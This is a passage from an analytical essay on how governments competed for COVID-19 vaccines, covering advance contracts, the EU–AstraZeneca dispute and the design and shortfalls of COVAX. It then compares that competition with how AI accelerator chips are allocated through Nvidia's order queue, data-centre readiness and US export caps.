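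Israel also offered Pfizer data. Under the *Real-World Epidemiological Evidence Collaboration Agreement*, dated 6 January 2021, the Israeli Ministry of Health sent the company weekly counts of COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions, patients on ventilators, deaths and vaccinations, broken down by age and other characteristics, but no individual records. Globes' *Israel publishes Pfizer vaccine data deal details* reported that Pfizer committed in return to deliver doses fast enough for the country to keep vaccinating until it reached herd immunity, the point at which too few people can catch the virus for it to keep spreading.

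The data were valuable because a clinical trial cannot show what happens when most of a country is vaccinated. Israel was a good place to study this. *Big data and the pursuit of herd immunity*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the country's small area, its diverse population and the community health organisations that could distribute doses quickly and monitor the effects.

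Other governments could not easily have copied the deal. Two doses for every Israeli comes to about 18 million, less than Pfizer and BioNTech planned to send the EU in the last weeks of 2020. The companies could supply Israel early with little difficulty, but they could not have done the same for a country of 80 million without delaying deliveries to many others. A second country's data would also have been worth less. Because the supply of doses was fixed, older people elsewhere waited while Israel vaccinated younger adults, though Israel's results gave those countries early evidence of how well the vaccine worked outside a trial.

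### The European Union and AstraZeneca

The EU had expected AstraZeneca to be its largest supplier in early 2021. In January the company announced that it would deliver far less than planned, attributing this to production problems at a Belgian site. It delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses promised for the first quarter, according to Medical Xpress' *Court order on AstraZeneca falls short of EU demand* (2021). AstraZeneca's plants in Britain kept supplying the British government during this time.

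Whether this broke the contract depended on the phrase "best reasonable efforts". Ascher (2021), a lawyer, explains in *Lawsuits Don't Make Vaccines* that AstraZeneca had promised to try hard but had not promised a result. The test was what a company of similar size and resources would have done, given the urgent need for a vaccine. That favoured AstraZeneca, because production of a new biological product often goes wrong at first.

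Two other clauses favoured the EU. AstraZeneca had warranted that no obligation to anyone else would prevent it from fulfilling the contract. The contract also counted the United Kingdom as part of the EU for choosing factories, so AstraZeneca should have been using its British plants too. Ascher contrasts the AstraZeneca contract with the EU's contract with CureVac, another vaccine maker, which expressly listed the company's commitments to other buyers as a possible cause of delay. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, argued that Britain had signed three months earlier and so had had more time to fix its production problems.

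The Commission took AstraZeneca to court in Brussels and asked for 90 million more doses by the end of June. In the interim ruling of 18 June, the judge found that the company had given Britain priority and had intentionally left its British site out of EU production, though that site's yield was twice that of the others. The order was milder than the Commission had requested. AstraZeneca had to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for €10 per dose per day, according to DW.

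According to the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021), the 50 million doses the court ordered included those delivered since the end of March, and AstraZeneca had already delivered more than 40 million. Both sides claimed victory. AstraZeneca told reporters that it would "substantially exceed" the required total by the end of June, three months early, according to Cyprus Mail's *AZ says EU loses legal bid for more supplies by end June* (2021).

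The European Commission and AstraZeneca settled on 3 September 2021, before the case reached a final judgment. According to the Commission's *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021* (2021), AstraZeneca made a firm commitment to deliver 135 million more doses by the end of the year and the last 65 million by the end of March 2022, which would bring the total to the 300 million in the contract. It would give price rebates, up to a cap, for any delay. By then the EU had fully vaccinated 70 per cent of its adults, largely with other companies' vaccines, so signing with several makers had protected it better than the lawsuit had.

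### Control over ingredients and equipment

Makers grew the AstraZeneca and Novavax vaccines in living cells, inside sterile plastic bags that lined large tanks called bioreactors, and then purified the product through special filters. A few companies, mostly American and European, made the bags and filters, and in 2021 nearly every vaccine maker wanted more of them. A government that could direct where those supplies went could get its own doses sooner without signing another contract with a vaccine maker.

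The United States used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government attach a priority rating to an order. A supplier must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and it passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The US government gave ratings to the vaccine makers it was funding. Suppliers could still ship abroad once they had met their rated orders, so this was not an export ban. But if a factory making filters is already at full capacity, a rated order makes its foreign customers wait longer.

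In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Joe Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. American officials said there was no embargo. Later that month the White House redirected supplies to India that the United States had ordered for its own production of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and said the supplies would allow India to make more than 20 million doses. In June it removed the priority ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines American regulators had not authorised.

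The number of doses other countries lost because of the ratings is still disputed. The redirected order suggests that supplies held for American use could have been made into vaccine elsewhere sooner. But bags and filters were scarce everywhere because so many manufacturers were expanding at once, and some foreign orders would have been late even without the ratings. Nobody has published a list of postponed shipments, so the effect of the ratings cannot be separated from that of the general shortage.

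The European Commission foresaw that its contracts with different vaccine makers might compete for the same vials and filling lines. In its contract with AstraZeneca, it agreed to help the company find ingredients and filling capacity, and accepted that a delay caused by one of its contracts with another maker would not count as a breach. In January 2021 the EU began requiring companies to get authorisation before exporting vaccines covered by its contracts. India later stopped most exports of finished doses.

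### What unequal supply cost in lives

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a model of how the virus spreads to recorded deaths in 185 countries and territories, then reran it as if nobody had been vaccinated. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year (range 13.7 to 15.9 million). When they instead used estimates of all deaths above the normal level, which include many that officials never recorded as COVID-19, the figure rose to 19.8 million.

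They also estimated how many more deaths vaccines would have prevented if every country had met the international coverage targets for the end of 2021. If every low-income country had vaccinated 20 per cent of its people, COVAX's target, vaccines would have prevented about 45 per cent more deaths in those countries than they did. If those countries had reached the WHO's target of 40 per cent, vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths as they did. Across all the countries that missed the 40 per cent target, meeting it would have prevented roughly 600,000 more deaths.

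In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) used a model that accounted for age in 152 countries to estimate what would have happened if the doses made in 2021 had been shared according to need. They estimated that this would have prevented more than a million deaths by the end of the year. Some rich countries would have had more infections, which Moore and colleagues think they could have offset by lifting restrictions more slowly. The prospect of more infections helps to explain why no rich government volunteered to share doses this way.

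*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) is the study most relevant to countries' places in the queue. It estimates that 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries would have avoided more than half of their COVID-19 deaths if they had vaccinated at the daily rate of selected rich countries. If they had started as early as rich countries but received no extra doses, they would still have avoided between 6 and 50 per cent of deaths, depending on the country.

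All these numbers are rough. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so their excess deaths have to be estimated with a model. The researchers also have to assume how people would have behaved in different circumstances. Without vaccines, for instance, many people would probably have stayed at home more as deaths mounted, and a model that leaves this out would overstate how many lives vaccines saved. Estimates of the lives that redistributing doses would have saved may also be too high, because some countries were short of freezers, nurses and willing patients.

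None of the three studies isolates the effect of advance purchase agreements. India's export halt, factory failures and late funding for COVAX also kept doses from poor countries. The estimates cover the harm from unequal vaccination whatever its cause, and early national buying accounts for an unknown share of it.

### For and against buying early

The main defence of the rich countries is that their money helped to create the doses that everyone later used. Thornton and colleagues argue that without advance agreements some vaccines might not have existed for anyone. Companies had reason to fear that the pandemic would fade before they could sell anything. Zika had waned a few years earlier, after UNICEF agreed to buy about 1.2 million Zika tests, and that agreement put the risk on UNICEF instead of the makers. The AstraZeneca contract directly supports the argument, since the €336 million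 went towards filling capacity and materials before the company knew whether its vaccine worked.

Output grew much faster than many people expected. In March 2021 KFF's *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Access* (2021) cited an estimate that there would not be enough doses for the world's population until at least 2023. By late 2021 factories were making about 1.5 billion doses a month, according to the Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Speedometer Blog*, which called distribution the remaining problem. Even so, 82 countries were not on track to vaccinate 40 per cent of their people by the end of that year.

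It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the contracts. Governments were paying for research directly, companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and regulators worked faster. Thornton and colleagues list all of these and conclude only that the prospect of large guaranteed sales probably influenced how much firms committed. High prices can also draw in new producers without any contract. Early in the pandemic, so many firms began making masks and other protective equipment that prices soon fell back to their old level, and buyers who had signed contracts at peak prices had overpaid.

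The more serious objection is that a government could have paid to expand production without claiming the first doses, letting them go to nurses and old people wherever they lived. Some economists proposed that buyers promise a fixed price to any maker whose vaccine met the standard, without tying particular doses to particular countries. Thornton and colleagues note that governments did not do this for COVID-19. It might have been less popular with voters, who were paying and wanted the vaccine themselves, and a government that expected no priority might have put in less money. The defence depends heavily on how much less, which nobody can say.

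The shortage did not determine how vaccine makers split their doses between rich and poor buyers. *Which roads lead to access?*, a 2024 comparison of vaccine makers, found that Moderna committed about 80 per cent of its doses to high-income countries and Pfizer/BioNTech about 67 per cent. AstraZeneca committed about 19 per cent to them and about half to lower-middle-income countries, mainly India. It had agreed to sell at cost during the pandemic and had licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute. AstraZeneca's commitments look much fairer than its rivals', but India's export stop kept many of those doses in the country when other buyers expected them.

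The defence also weakens with time. In the summer of 2020 a government could say that most of its contracts might never produce a vaccine. By the middle of 2021 several vaccines worked, factories were expanding and the main risk had passed, yet rich buyers kept ordering. On 20 May 2021 the Commission signed a third contract with Pfizer and BioNTech, which EUbusiness puts at 900 million doses with an option on 900 million more, for a bloc of about 450 million people. It had reasons, including boosters, new variants and the trouble with AstraZeneca. But many poorer countries had not yet vaccinated their health workers, and fear that every candidate might fail no longer explained the size of the order.

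## How COVAX worked and why it fell short

While rich governments signed their own contracts in 2020, a few international organisations tried to persuade countries to buy vaccines together. In April the WHO, the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-Accelerator), a partnership to develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines. COVAX was its vaccine arm. Gavi, a public–private partnership that pays for vaccines in poor countries, held the money and signed the contracts. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funded companies that were developing vaccines. The WHO wrote the rules for dividing doses among countries, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, did much of the buying and shipping.

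During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, poorer countries depended on doses that richer countries no longer wanted. COVAX's founders hoped to avoid a repeat by putting rich and poor countries in the same queue for vaccines.

### What members paid for

COVAX eventually had 193 members in two groups. Self-financing members, mostly high- and upper-middle-income countries, paid for their own doses, partly in advance. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer economies through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. In September 2020, Gavi's *COVAX Facility Operationalisation and Vaccine Programme* (2020) asked the organisation's board to decide how the two groups would together buy up to 2 billion doses.

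The fund's name was misleading. An advance market commitment is normally an open promise to buy from any maker whose vaccine meets a set standard. Gavi had used one for pneumococcal vaccines, backed by $1.5 billion and legal terms that took years to write. COVAX's planners intended something similar but lacked the money and time. Instead, the fund collected donations, and Gavi negotiated advance purchase agreements with one maker at a time.

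For a rich country, COVAX membership was insurance. If every vaccine it had ordered failed, COVAX might still have a contract for one that worked. In return, the rich country's money would make COVAX a bigger customer, able to sign with more makers and ask for lower prices. The insurance was worth most to a country with one or two contracts of its own, little to a country with seven or eight, and almost nothing once a vaccine the country had ordered passed its trials.

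Some of COVAX's terms favoured richer members. At Britain's urging, it offered self-financing members an optional arrangement that let them turn down particular vaccines and order enough for up to half of their people. In the poorest countries, donors were paying for vaccines for a much smaller share of the population.

### How COVAX planned to divide the doses

The WHO published the allocation rule in September 2020 (WHO 2020). In phase 1, each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 per cent of its people. The WHO judged that this would cover most health workers, people over 65 and younger people with dangerous underlying conditions. The first doses would cover 3 per cent of each country's people, roughly the highest share of doctors, nurses, midwives and community health workers in any country.

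In phase 2, countries at greater risk would receive their doses faster. The WHO proposed a risk score based on threat and vulnerability. Threat depended on how quickly the virus was spreading in a country and whether the country was entering its flu season. Vulnerability depended on the reach of basic health services and how full the hospitals were. The WHO left out death rates because countries counted deaths too differently to compare them. *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* (2020), a guide for governments, added that the score would apply only if doses were severely short, and would change the speed of delivery but not the number of doses. It predicted that lower-risk countries would wait a few weeks longer.

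Suppose COVAX has two members. Arden is rich, pays for its own doses and has 10 million people. Belmar is poor, relies on donors and has 20 million. Both want to vaccinate 40 per cent of their people with a two-dose vaccine, and COVAX receives 6 million doses a month.

In the first month COVAX sends enough doses to cover 3 per cent of each population, 600,000 to Arden and 1.2 million to Belmar. It divides the remaining 4.2 million in the same proportion, so Arden ends the month with 2 million doses and Belmar with 4 million, enough for each to vaccinate 10 per cent of its people. A second month with the same supply brings both to 20 per cent and ends phase 1.

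Belmar's hospitals are full and its epidemic is growing, so it scores higher for risk. The WHO had not settled how to turn scores into doses, so suppose the scores entitle Belmar to two and a half times as many doses per person as Arden.

| Month | Doses to Arden | Doses to Belmar | Arden's coverage | Belmar's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (phase 1) | 2 million | 4 million | 10% | 10% |
| 2 (phase 1) | 2 million | 4 million | 20% | 20% |
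| 3 (phase 2) | 1 million | 5 million | 25% | 32.5% |
| 4 (phase 2) | 3 million | 3 million | 40% | 40% |

Belmar needs only 3 million more doses in the fourth month, so Arden gets the rest and catches up. Real allocations would have been less regular. A very small country could receive several months' supply in one shipment, and a country that was not ready could miss a round and catch up later. COVAX also planned to reserve 5 per cent of its doses for refugees and others whom national programmes might miss.

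Suppose Arden has also bought vaccine directly and has vaccinated 60 per cent of its people by the end of the second month. Under the phase 1 rule, COVAX still sends it 4 million doses. If those doses had gone to Belmar, Belmar would have reached 30 per cent instead of 20.

The WHO accepted this because it wanted every government to know in advance roughly what it would get, and expected that certainty to attract members. A rule based on need from the start would have offered rich countries almost nothing for their money. But the proportional rule worked well only if most rich members relied on COVAX, and few did.

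### Money that came after the national contracts

Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) evaluated the scheme's first two years for Gavi in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*. They found that COVAX began raising money for poorer members in mid-2020 with a request for $2 billion. By December donors had pledged $2.4 billion but paid only $400 million, mostly because governments first needed parliamentary or other approval.

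Gavi's rules allowed it to sign binding contracts only if it had the resources to honour them. Gavi could have covered the shortfall with its own core funds, but its audit and finance committee at first refused. Gavi's negotiators therefore signed non-binding letters with several vaccine makers, and only some became contracts.

By August 2020 the United States had agreements with at least six developers for 800 million doses, while COVAX had one agreement, with the Serum Institute of India. At the end of the year COVAX had two agreements, for 200 million doses from the Serum Institute and 170 million from AstraZeneca. It added Pfizer in January 2021, for only 40 million doses. Accounts differ on whether that was all Pfizer offered or COVAX didn't want more because the vaccine needed ultra-cold storage.

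Cooper and colleagues report that, before COVAX's design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had indicated they would not buy through it. Many other countries joined but also bought doses on their own. In the third round of allocation, for deliveries between April and June 2021, COVAX set aside 270,000 doses for Britain, which had given a first dose to about 20 per cent of its people by February and reached 60 per cent by June. In many poorer countries, first-dose coverage was still below 10 per cent at the end of 2021.

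COVAX allocated almost 500 million doses this way over six rounds, without counting the doses members had obtained elsewhere. Staff at Gavi and the WHO disagreed about whether to count those doses. The reasons against doing so were that COVAX had legal obligations to its self-financing members, the data on other supplies were poor, and it seemed unfair to penalise a government for finding doses that COVAX could not provide. COVAX began to favour countries with low coverage in September 2021, after using the proportional rule through the worst of the shortage, when demand for vaccination was also highest.

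### The Serum Institute and India's export stop

COVAX's largest early bet was on the Serum Institute, which had supplied Gavi for years and was preparing to make the AstraZeneca and Novavax vaccines. Both could be stored in an ordinary refrigerator, which suited countries with few freezers. Gavi ordered 200 million doses at $3 each and paid half the price, $300 million, in advance. The Gates Foundation provided the money because Gavi did not have it. The Serum Institute was to spend it on extra production lines to supply COVAX's poorer members.

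This worked at first. India received 10 million doses through COVAX in January 2021, and Ghana received the first international shipment on 24 February. Six weeks later COVAX had sent 38 million doses to 100 countries. Poor countries usually wait years for a new vaccine, but this time some received one less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating.

Then a severe second wave of infections struck India, and the government stopped vaccine exports. COVAX had expected 64 per cent of its doses in the first five months of 2021 to come from the Serum Institute, 30 per cent from AstraZeneca and 6 per cent from Pfizer. More than 110 million Serum Institute doses were due before May. By October the company had supplied about 867 million doses to India's own programme, some of them from production lines that Gavi and the Gates Foundation had paid for. Those doses protected many people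 in a lower-middle-income country, so the investment was not wasted. But few Serum Institute doses reached COVAX's other members until late in the year.

COVAX could not replace them quickly. It signed with Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson in May, and with the Chinese companies Clover, Sinovac and Sinopharm in June and July. Moderna agreed to supply only small amounts in 2021, and some of the other vaccines had not yet received WHO authorisation. Most of COVAX's contracts also lacked enforceable delivery dates, a problem the EU had already faced in its dispute with AstraZeneca.

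When the WHO published its allocation rule, the Pulitzer Center carried a warning from a researcher named Phelan that countries might use export controls to keep vaccines from COVAX. UNICEF had already had trouble getting protective equipment out of India. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless consider COVAX's reliance on the Serum Institute reasonable, because they could not identify another supplier willing and able to provide as many doses in early 2021.

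### Donated doses

Rich countries had bought more vaccine than they needed, so COVAX turned to their surplus. Its founders had left donations out of the original plan because donated doses had arrived late in the 2009 flu pandemic. Gavi published principles for accepting donations in December 2020 but made few practical preparations, so it had to work out the procedures when offers arrived in spring 2021.

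Each donation needed an agreement between Gavi, the donor country and the manufacturer, partly to settle who was liable for side effects. The recipient's regulator had to accept that vaccine, and its clinics needed the right refrigerators and syringes. Some donors chose which countries could have their doses, which risked moving COVAX away from its allocation rule. By the time everyone had agreed, some doses were close to expiry. Countries refused some of these and threw others away. Staff who dealt with recipient governments told the evaluators they felt pressured to get donations accepted even where people did not want them, though others at COVAX disputed this.

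The best-planned donation came from the United States. In June 2021 the US government arranged for Pfizer to make 500 million doses for COVAX, and in September it doubled the number. It donated some and let COVAX buy others under its agreement with Pfizer. Because these doses came from the factory on a schedule, health ministries could prepare for them, which was hard to do with another country's surplus doses.

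Donations of all kinds supplied about half of the doses COVAX delivered in 2021. They rescued the scheme, but they also let donors control when doses arrived and sometimes where they went. COVAX's founders had created a common pool to avoid this dependence on donors.

### Getting doses to people

Gavi had assumed that others, above all the World Bank, would pay for getting vaccines from airports to clinics. The World Bank had a large COVID-19 programme, but countries used more of the money to buy vaccines than Gavi expected, and government approval of the loans took time. Gavi approved $150 million for refrigeration and technical advice in September 2020, and another $775 million in June 2021, four months after the first deliveries. By the end of 2021, countries had requested $400 million and Gavi had approved about $243 million of those requests.

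Changing suppliers made matters worse. Gavi had bought ordinary refrigeration because it expected to deliver few vaccines like Pfizer's, which need ultra-cold storage. After India stopped exporting vaccines, Pfizer became COVAX's most important supplier, and UNICEF had to deliver 800 ultra-cold freezers to 70 countries.

By the end of 2021 COVAX had supplied enough vaccine to give about 22 per cent of people in low-income countries a first dose, yet only 9 per cent had received one from any source. Some of the gap was due to delay, since many doses had arrived in the last few weeks. But in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, officials moved vaccine by air or on very long road journeys and could not easily send it elsewhere if few people came for it. Health officials in Senegal said that COVAX's doses came after public interest had faded and rumours about the AstraZeneca vaccine had spread.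 Late supply had therefore reduced demand, so judging by the doses left unused at the end of the year understates what an earlier shipment might have achieved.

Legal problems blocked almost all of the doses that COVAX had reserved for refugees. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, which the EU had given them but many aid agencies could not. COVAX's planners had assumed that the companies would waive this demand. By the end of 2021, COVAX had shipped 3.2 million doses from the reserve, compared with the 100 million suggested in its guide for governments.

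### The target and the result

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but Cooper and colleagues count 957 million, delivered to 145 countries. The target was 950 million doses each for donor-funded and self-financing members. COVAX shipped 833 million to the donor-funded members but only about 110 million to the self-financing ones, so roughly four fifths of the shortfall was in doses for countries that were supposed to pay for their own.

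Many of those countries had found vaccine elsewhere. Self-financing members received only about 2 per cent of their doses from COVAX in 2021. Brazil eventually got 3 per cent of its doses from the scheme and gave back the rest of its allocation. The delay hurt others, including Colombia, which had to vaccinate its priority groups with doses from other sources.

The headline figure of less than half overstates how badly COVAX missed its target for poor countries, but the annual total doesn't show how late the doses arrived. Deliveries were small and irregular for the first six months, rose slowly in the summer and reached large volumes only in the last quarter. Older people and nurses who could have had a dose in April often waited until November or later. Low-income countries had few other sources when COVAX was late, because it supplied 79 per cent of the doses delivered to them in 2021.

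In 2022 the shortage became a surplus. COVAX had access to up to 4 billion doses, but demand had collapsed, and it was liable for perhaps several billion dollars' worth of vaccine that few countries wanted. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) describes how Gavi renegotiated its contracts to limit the waste but kept accepting donations, probably under pressure from rich donors. By the time COVAX closed in December 2023, it had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries, according to Itad, the consultancy that carried out the first evaluation. This roughly met its 2021 target, two years late.

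### Bad luck and slow money, or a bad design

Gavi has argued that COVAX lacked cash when it needed it. On this view, the design was sound, but donors paid too slowly and India's second wave came at the worst time. Supporters of this explanation want a fund that can release billions of dollars as soon as the next pandemic begins.

Critics, including scholars of global health law, think COVAX would have failed even if its funding had arrived promptly. It relied on governments to hold back and on companies to serve a poor customer alongside rich ones, though no law required either to do so. Political scientists describe international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates abroad while answering to voters at home. A prime minister could promise solidarity at a summit, but would have struggled to tell voters that their 50-year-old parents would have to wait while nurses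 in another country went first. The critics say this was already clear from governments' own contracts before the first vaccine was ready.

The sequence of events gives some support to the explanation that COVAX fell short for lack of money. One analysis that Cooper and colleagues cite found that buyers who signed earlier received their doses earlier, though it did not include COVAX. A pool with $2 billion in May 2020 could have signed sooner and with more makers. But some senior people inside the scheme told the evaluators that no finished contract waited for cash, while others insisted that some did. By early 2021, COVAX had enough money to buy much of what it needed at the prices it had agreed, yet it did not sign with Moderna or Johnson & Johnson until May, so lack of money probably did not delay those contracts. Gavi also caused part of the earlier delay by choosing not to risk its core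 funds.

Even with more cash, COVAX might not have outcompeted rich governments. It paid an estimated $6.75 for a Pfizer dose, while high-income countries paid about $20.85 on average, so a company short of doses had an obvious reason to supply those countries first. No manufacturer has admitted doing so, and late deliveries had other causes, including production problems and COVAX's inexperience with such large deals. Many of the people the evaluators interviewed still believed that manufacturers had put COVAX behind richer buyers. If they were right, a faster fund would have helped only if it was also willing to pay much more.

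The bad-luck explanation rests mainly on India's export stop. At the time, COVAX's contracts with the Serum Institute covered 240 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. Even if all of them had arrived in addition to what COVAX delivered, the 2021 total would have been about 1.2 billion. The Serum Institute had also agreed to supply 300 million doses of the Novavax vaccine, but regulators had not yet approved it, and COVAX held options on hundreds of millions more doses that might not have come. The export stop therefore explains the spring and summer delays, which mattered more to the poorest countries, far better than it explains the billion-dose shortfall.

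The export stop was only partly bad luck. Nobody could have predicted the date of India's second wave, but a government facing one was always likely to keep the vaccine made on its own territory. Rich governments did much the same through their contracts. COVAX had nevertheless put nearly two thirds of its early supply where one government could cut it off. RTI International names this dependence on a single source as the main reason for the shortage before 2022, while Cooper and colleagues put more weight on COVAX's weakness as a buyer. The two findings are compatible, because a stronger buyer would have had other makers to turn to.

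The critics have a stronger case about the rich countries. The largest economies chose not to buy through COVAX in mid-2020, before donors were late with any money and long before India stopped exports. The run of successful vaccine candidates then helped countries with many contracts and removed their remaining reason to rely on the pool. Cooper and colleagues found that COVAX's designers knew rich countries would buy for themselves but did not expect them to buy so much or so early.

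The critics' own remedy is harder to defend. They would have required companies to share their patents and production methods so that each region could make its own vaccine instead of relying on doses from abroad. Brazil offers some evidence for this approach. In June 2020 it agreed technology transfers with AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac, and by the end of 2021 they had provided 55 per cent of its doses. But Brazil already had experienced vaccine manufacturers and spent about $350 million on the AstraZeneca transfer alone. Most low-income countries had no comparable factories. The Serum Institute also made its vaccine through a technology transfer, and when India kept the output, countries without factories lost their supply.

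Compulsory sharing would also have met resistance from the same governments. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and similar rights on COVID-19 products. More than 100 countries came to support this, but a few rich members held it up, and only a much narrower version passed, in June 2022. Governments that would not delay their own vaccinations were not obviously more willing to force their drug companies to give away their methods. Sharing technology would not have made voters wait longer for a dose, so it might have been easier to win with more effort, though it is impossible to say how much easier.

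Outside reviewers harshly criticized the whole ACT-Accelerator. Its governing council commissioned WHO's *External Evaluation of the Access To COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A)* (2022), which consultants did in three months. According to the Norwegian government's *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator*, the consultants drew on more than 100 interviews and 71 survey responses. Devex's *Ditch ACT-A?* reported that they considered COVAX too ambitious and doubted that the ACT-Accelerator was the best model for another pandemic. Usher's Lancet news report *ACT-A* (2022) called their verdict devastating. WHO (2022) acknowledged limitations in the work but valued the testimony from countries in Africa, Asia and South America that had used the scheme. Such opinions are good evidence of how COVAX treated its members but weaker evidence of why the doses were late.

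Cooper and colleagues had more time and more documents, and their recommendations draw on both sides. Like Gavi, they want money available at the start of an outbreak. They would also have planners assume that rich countries will serve their own people first and that most companies will prioritize profit. They argue that a future pool should mainly serve countries that cannot buy for themselves, and should admit richer ones only if that does not slow supply to the rest. They also want its contracts to require companies to disclose their delivery queues. COVAX's delays had made regional bodies, including the African Union's, more eager to buy for their own members.

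## How governments compete for accelerators

Companies place most orders for accelerators, and no worldwide scheme pools purchases as COVAX did for COVID-19 vaccines. Governments therefore compete by influencing which orders a seller may fill and how soon. They grant or refuse export licences, make deals with one another and speed up power connections for data centres. The United States has the most influence, because American companies design most of the leading accelerators and American export law also covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

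### How Nvidia decides who goes first

Nvidia rations its chips before any government gets involved. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told Patel in *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026, that Nvidia works out forecasts with customers, but they have no claim on chips until they place a purchase order. He said Nvidia then fills orders first come, first served, though it may pass over a customer whose data centre is not ready. He also said it never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to its quoted price even if demand soars.

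Suppose a German company orders 10,000 accelerators in January for a data centre that will have power in December. A Texan company orders the same number in March for a site that will be ready in June. If the chips leave the factory in June, Nvidia can send them to Texas even though the German company ordered first.

Huang has an interest in making the queue sound simple and fair. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes him as always closely watching how Nvidia allocates chips among its cloud customers, which suggests more discretion than a first-come rule allows. Nvidia also invests in its customers. Huang cited a $30 billion investment in OpenAI and said that when Nvidia backs one model developer, it tries to back them all to avoid picking winners. Even so, its money helps customers place the orders that secure their positions in the queue.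 Fortune (2024) reported that customers saw each chip they received as an advantage for them and a disadvantage for anyone who went without.

Nvidia is also a buyer, and it reserves its suppliers' output on a scale no government matched for vaccines. Its purchase commitments to chip factories, memory makers and packaging firms were nearly $100 billion when Patel spoke to Huang. Those commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The $111 billion increase almost equalled Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments at $540 billion, including those to customers.

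Like the rich countries' vaccine contracts, these commitments help pay for new capacity and reserve its output. In November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to add capacity for substrates, the boards that packaged chips sit on. Huang told Patel that suppliers will invest for Nvidia because they know it can sell whatever they make. A company with a rival design has to get its memory and packaging from what remains, as Google did when it received less packaging than it had requested.

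### Power connections as a place in the queue

Nvidia prefers customers who are ready, which gives governments an indirect way to move their own companies forward. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates how long a large data centre takes from project approval to running chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the fastest of the ten countries studied, at about 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain took 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. In the paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million.

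The United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the EU less than 5 per cent. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by December. Also in June, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for large AI computing centres, but by December it had not yet issued a formal call for proposals.

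Slow construction explains only part of that gap, because most frontier developers are American and would probably have built much of their capacity at home anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn that individual projects vary widely and that much of the data is private, so their ranking of countries is more reliable than any single figure.

A government can also announce a large supply of chips long before it has anywhere to put them. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 accelerators to the South Korean government and several Korean companies. Eight months later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues still listed South Korea among the American allies with no major AI computing site known to be in operation. Canada's bilateral vaccine contracts of 2020 similarly gave it a claim to many more doses than it received in its first deliveries.

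### Country caps and their withdrawal

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, tried to set every country's access to accelerators in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could import accelerators with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could import almost none. Every other country faced a cap on imports.

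The framework counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The basic cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips a year for each buyer did not count towards the cap. Data-centre operators that met security requirements could apply to build beyond the cap, and a government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington.

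These caps were low by the standards of frontier developers. If each chip at Abilene is about as fast as a B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, that one site had 3.6 billion TPP at the end of 2025, more than four times what the basic cap would have allowed a whole country over three years.

The caps also did not adjust for population, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic allowance as Portugal, with about 10 million. COVAX, by contrast, initially allocated vaccine doses in proportion to population. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, so a company in Poland would have faced limits that one in Germany would not.

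The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, after chip companies and American partners protested. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters were then unsure for a year and a half which parts still applied. The government formally removed most of the framework in November 2026. Since the caps never limited trade, nobody knows whether buyers in the middle group would have accepted them, smuggled chips or turned to Chinese suppliers.

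### Deals with the Gulf states and others

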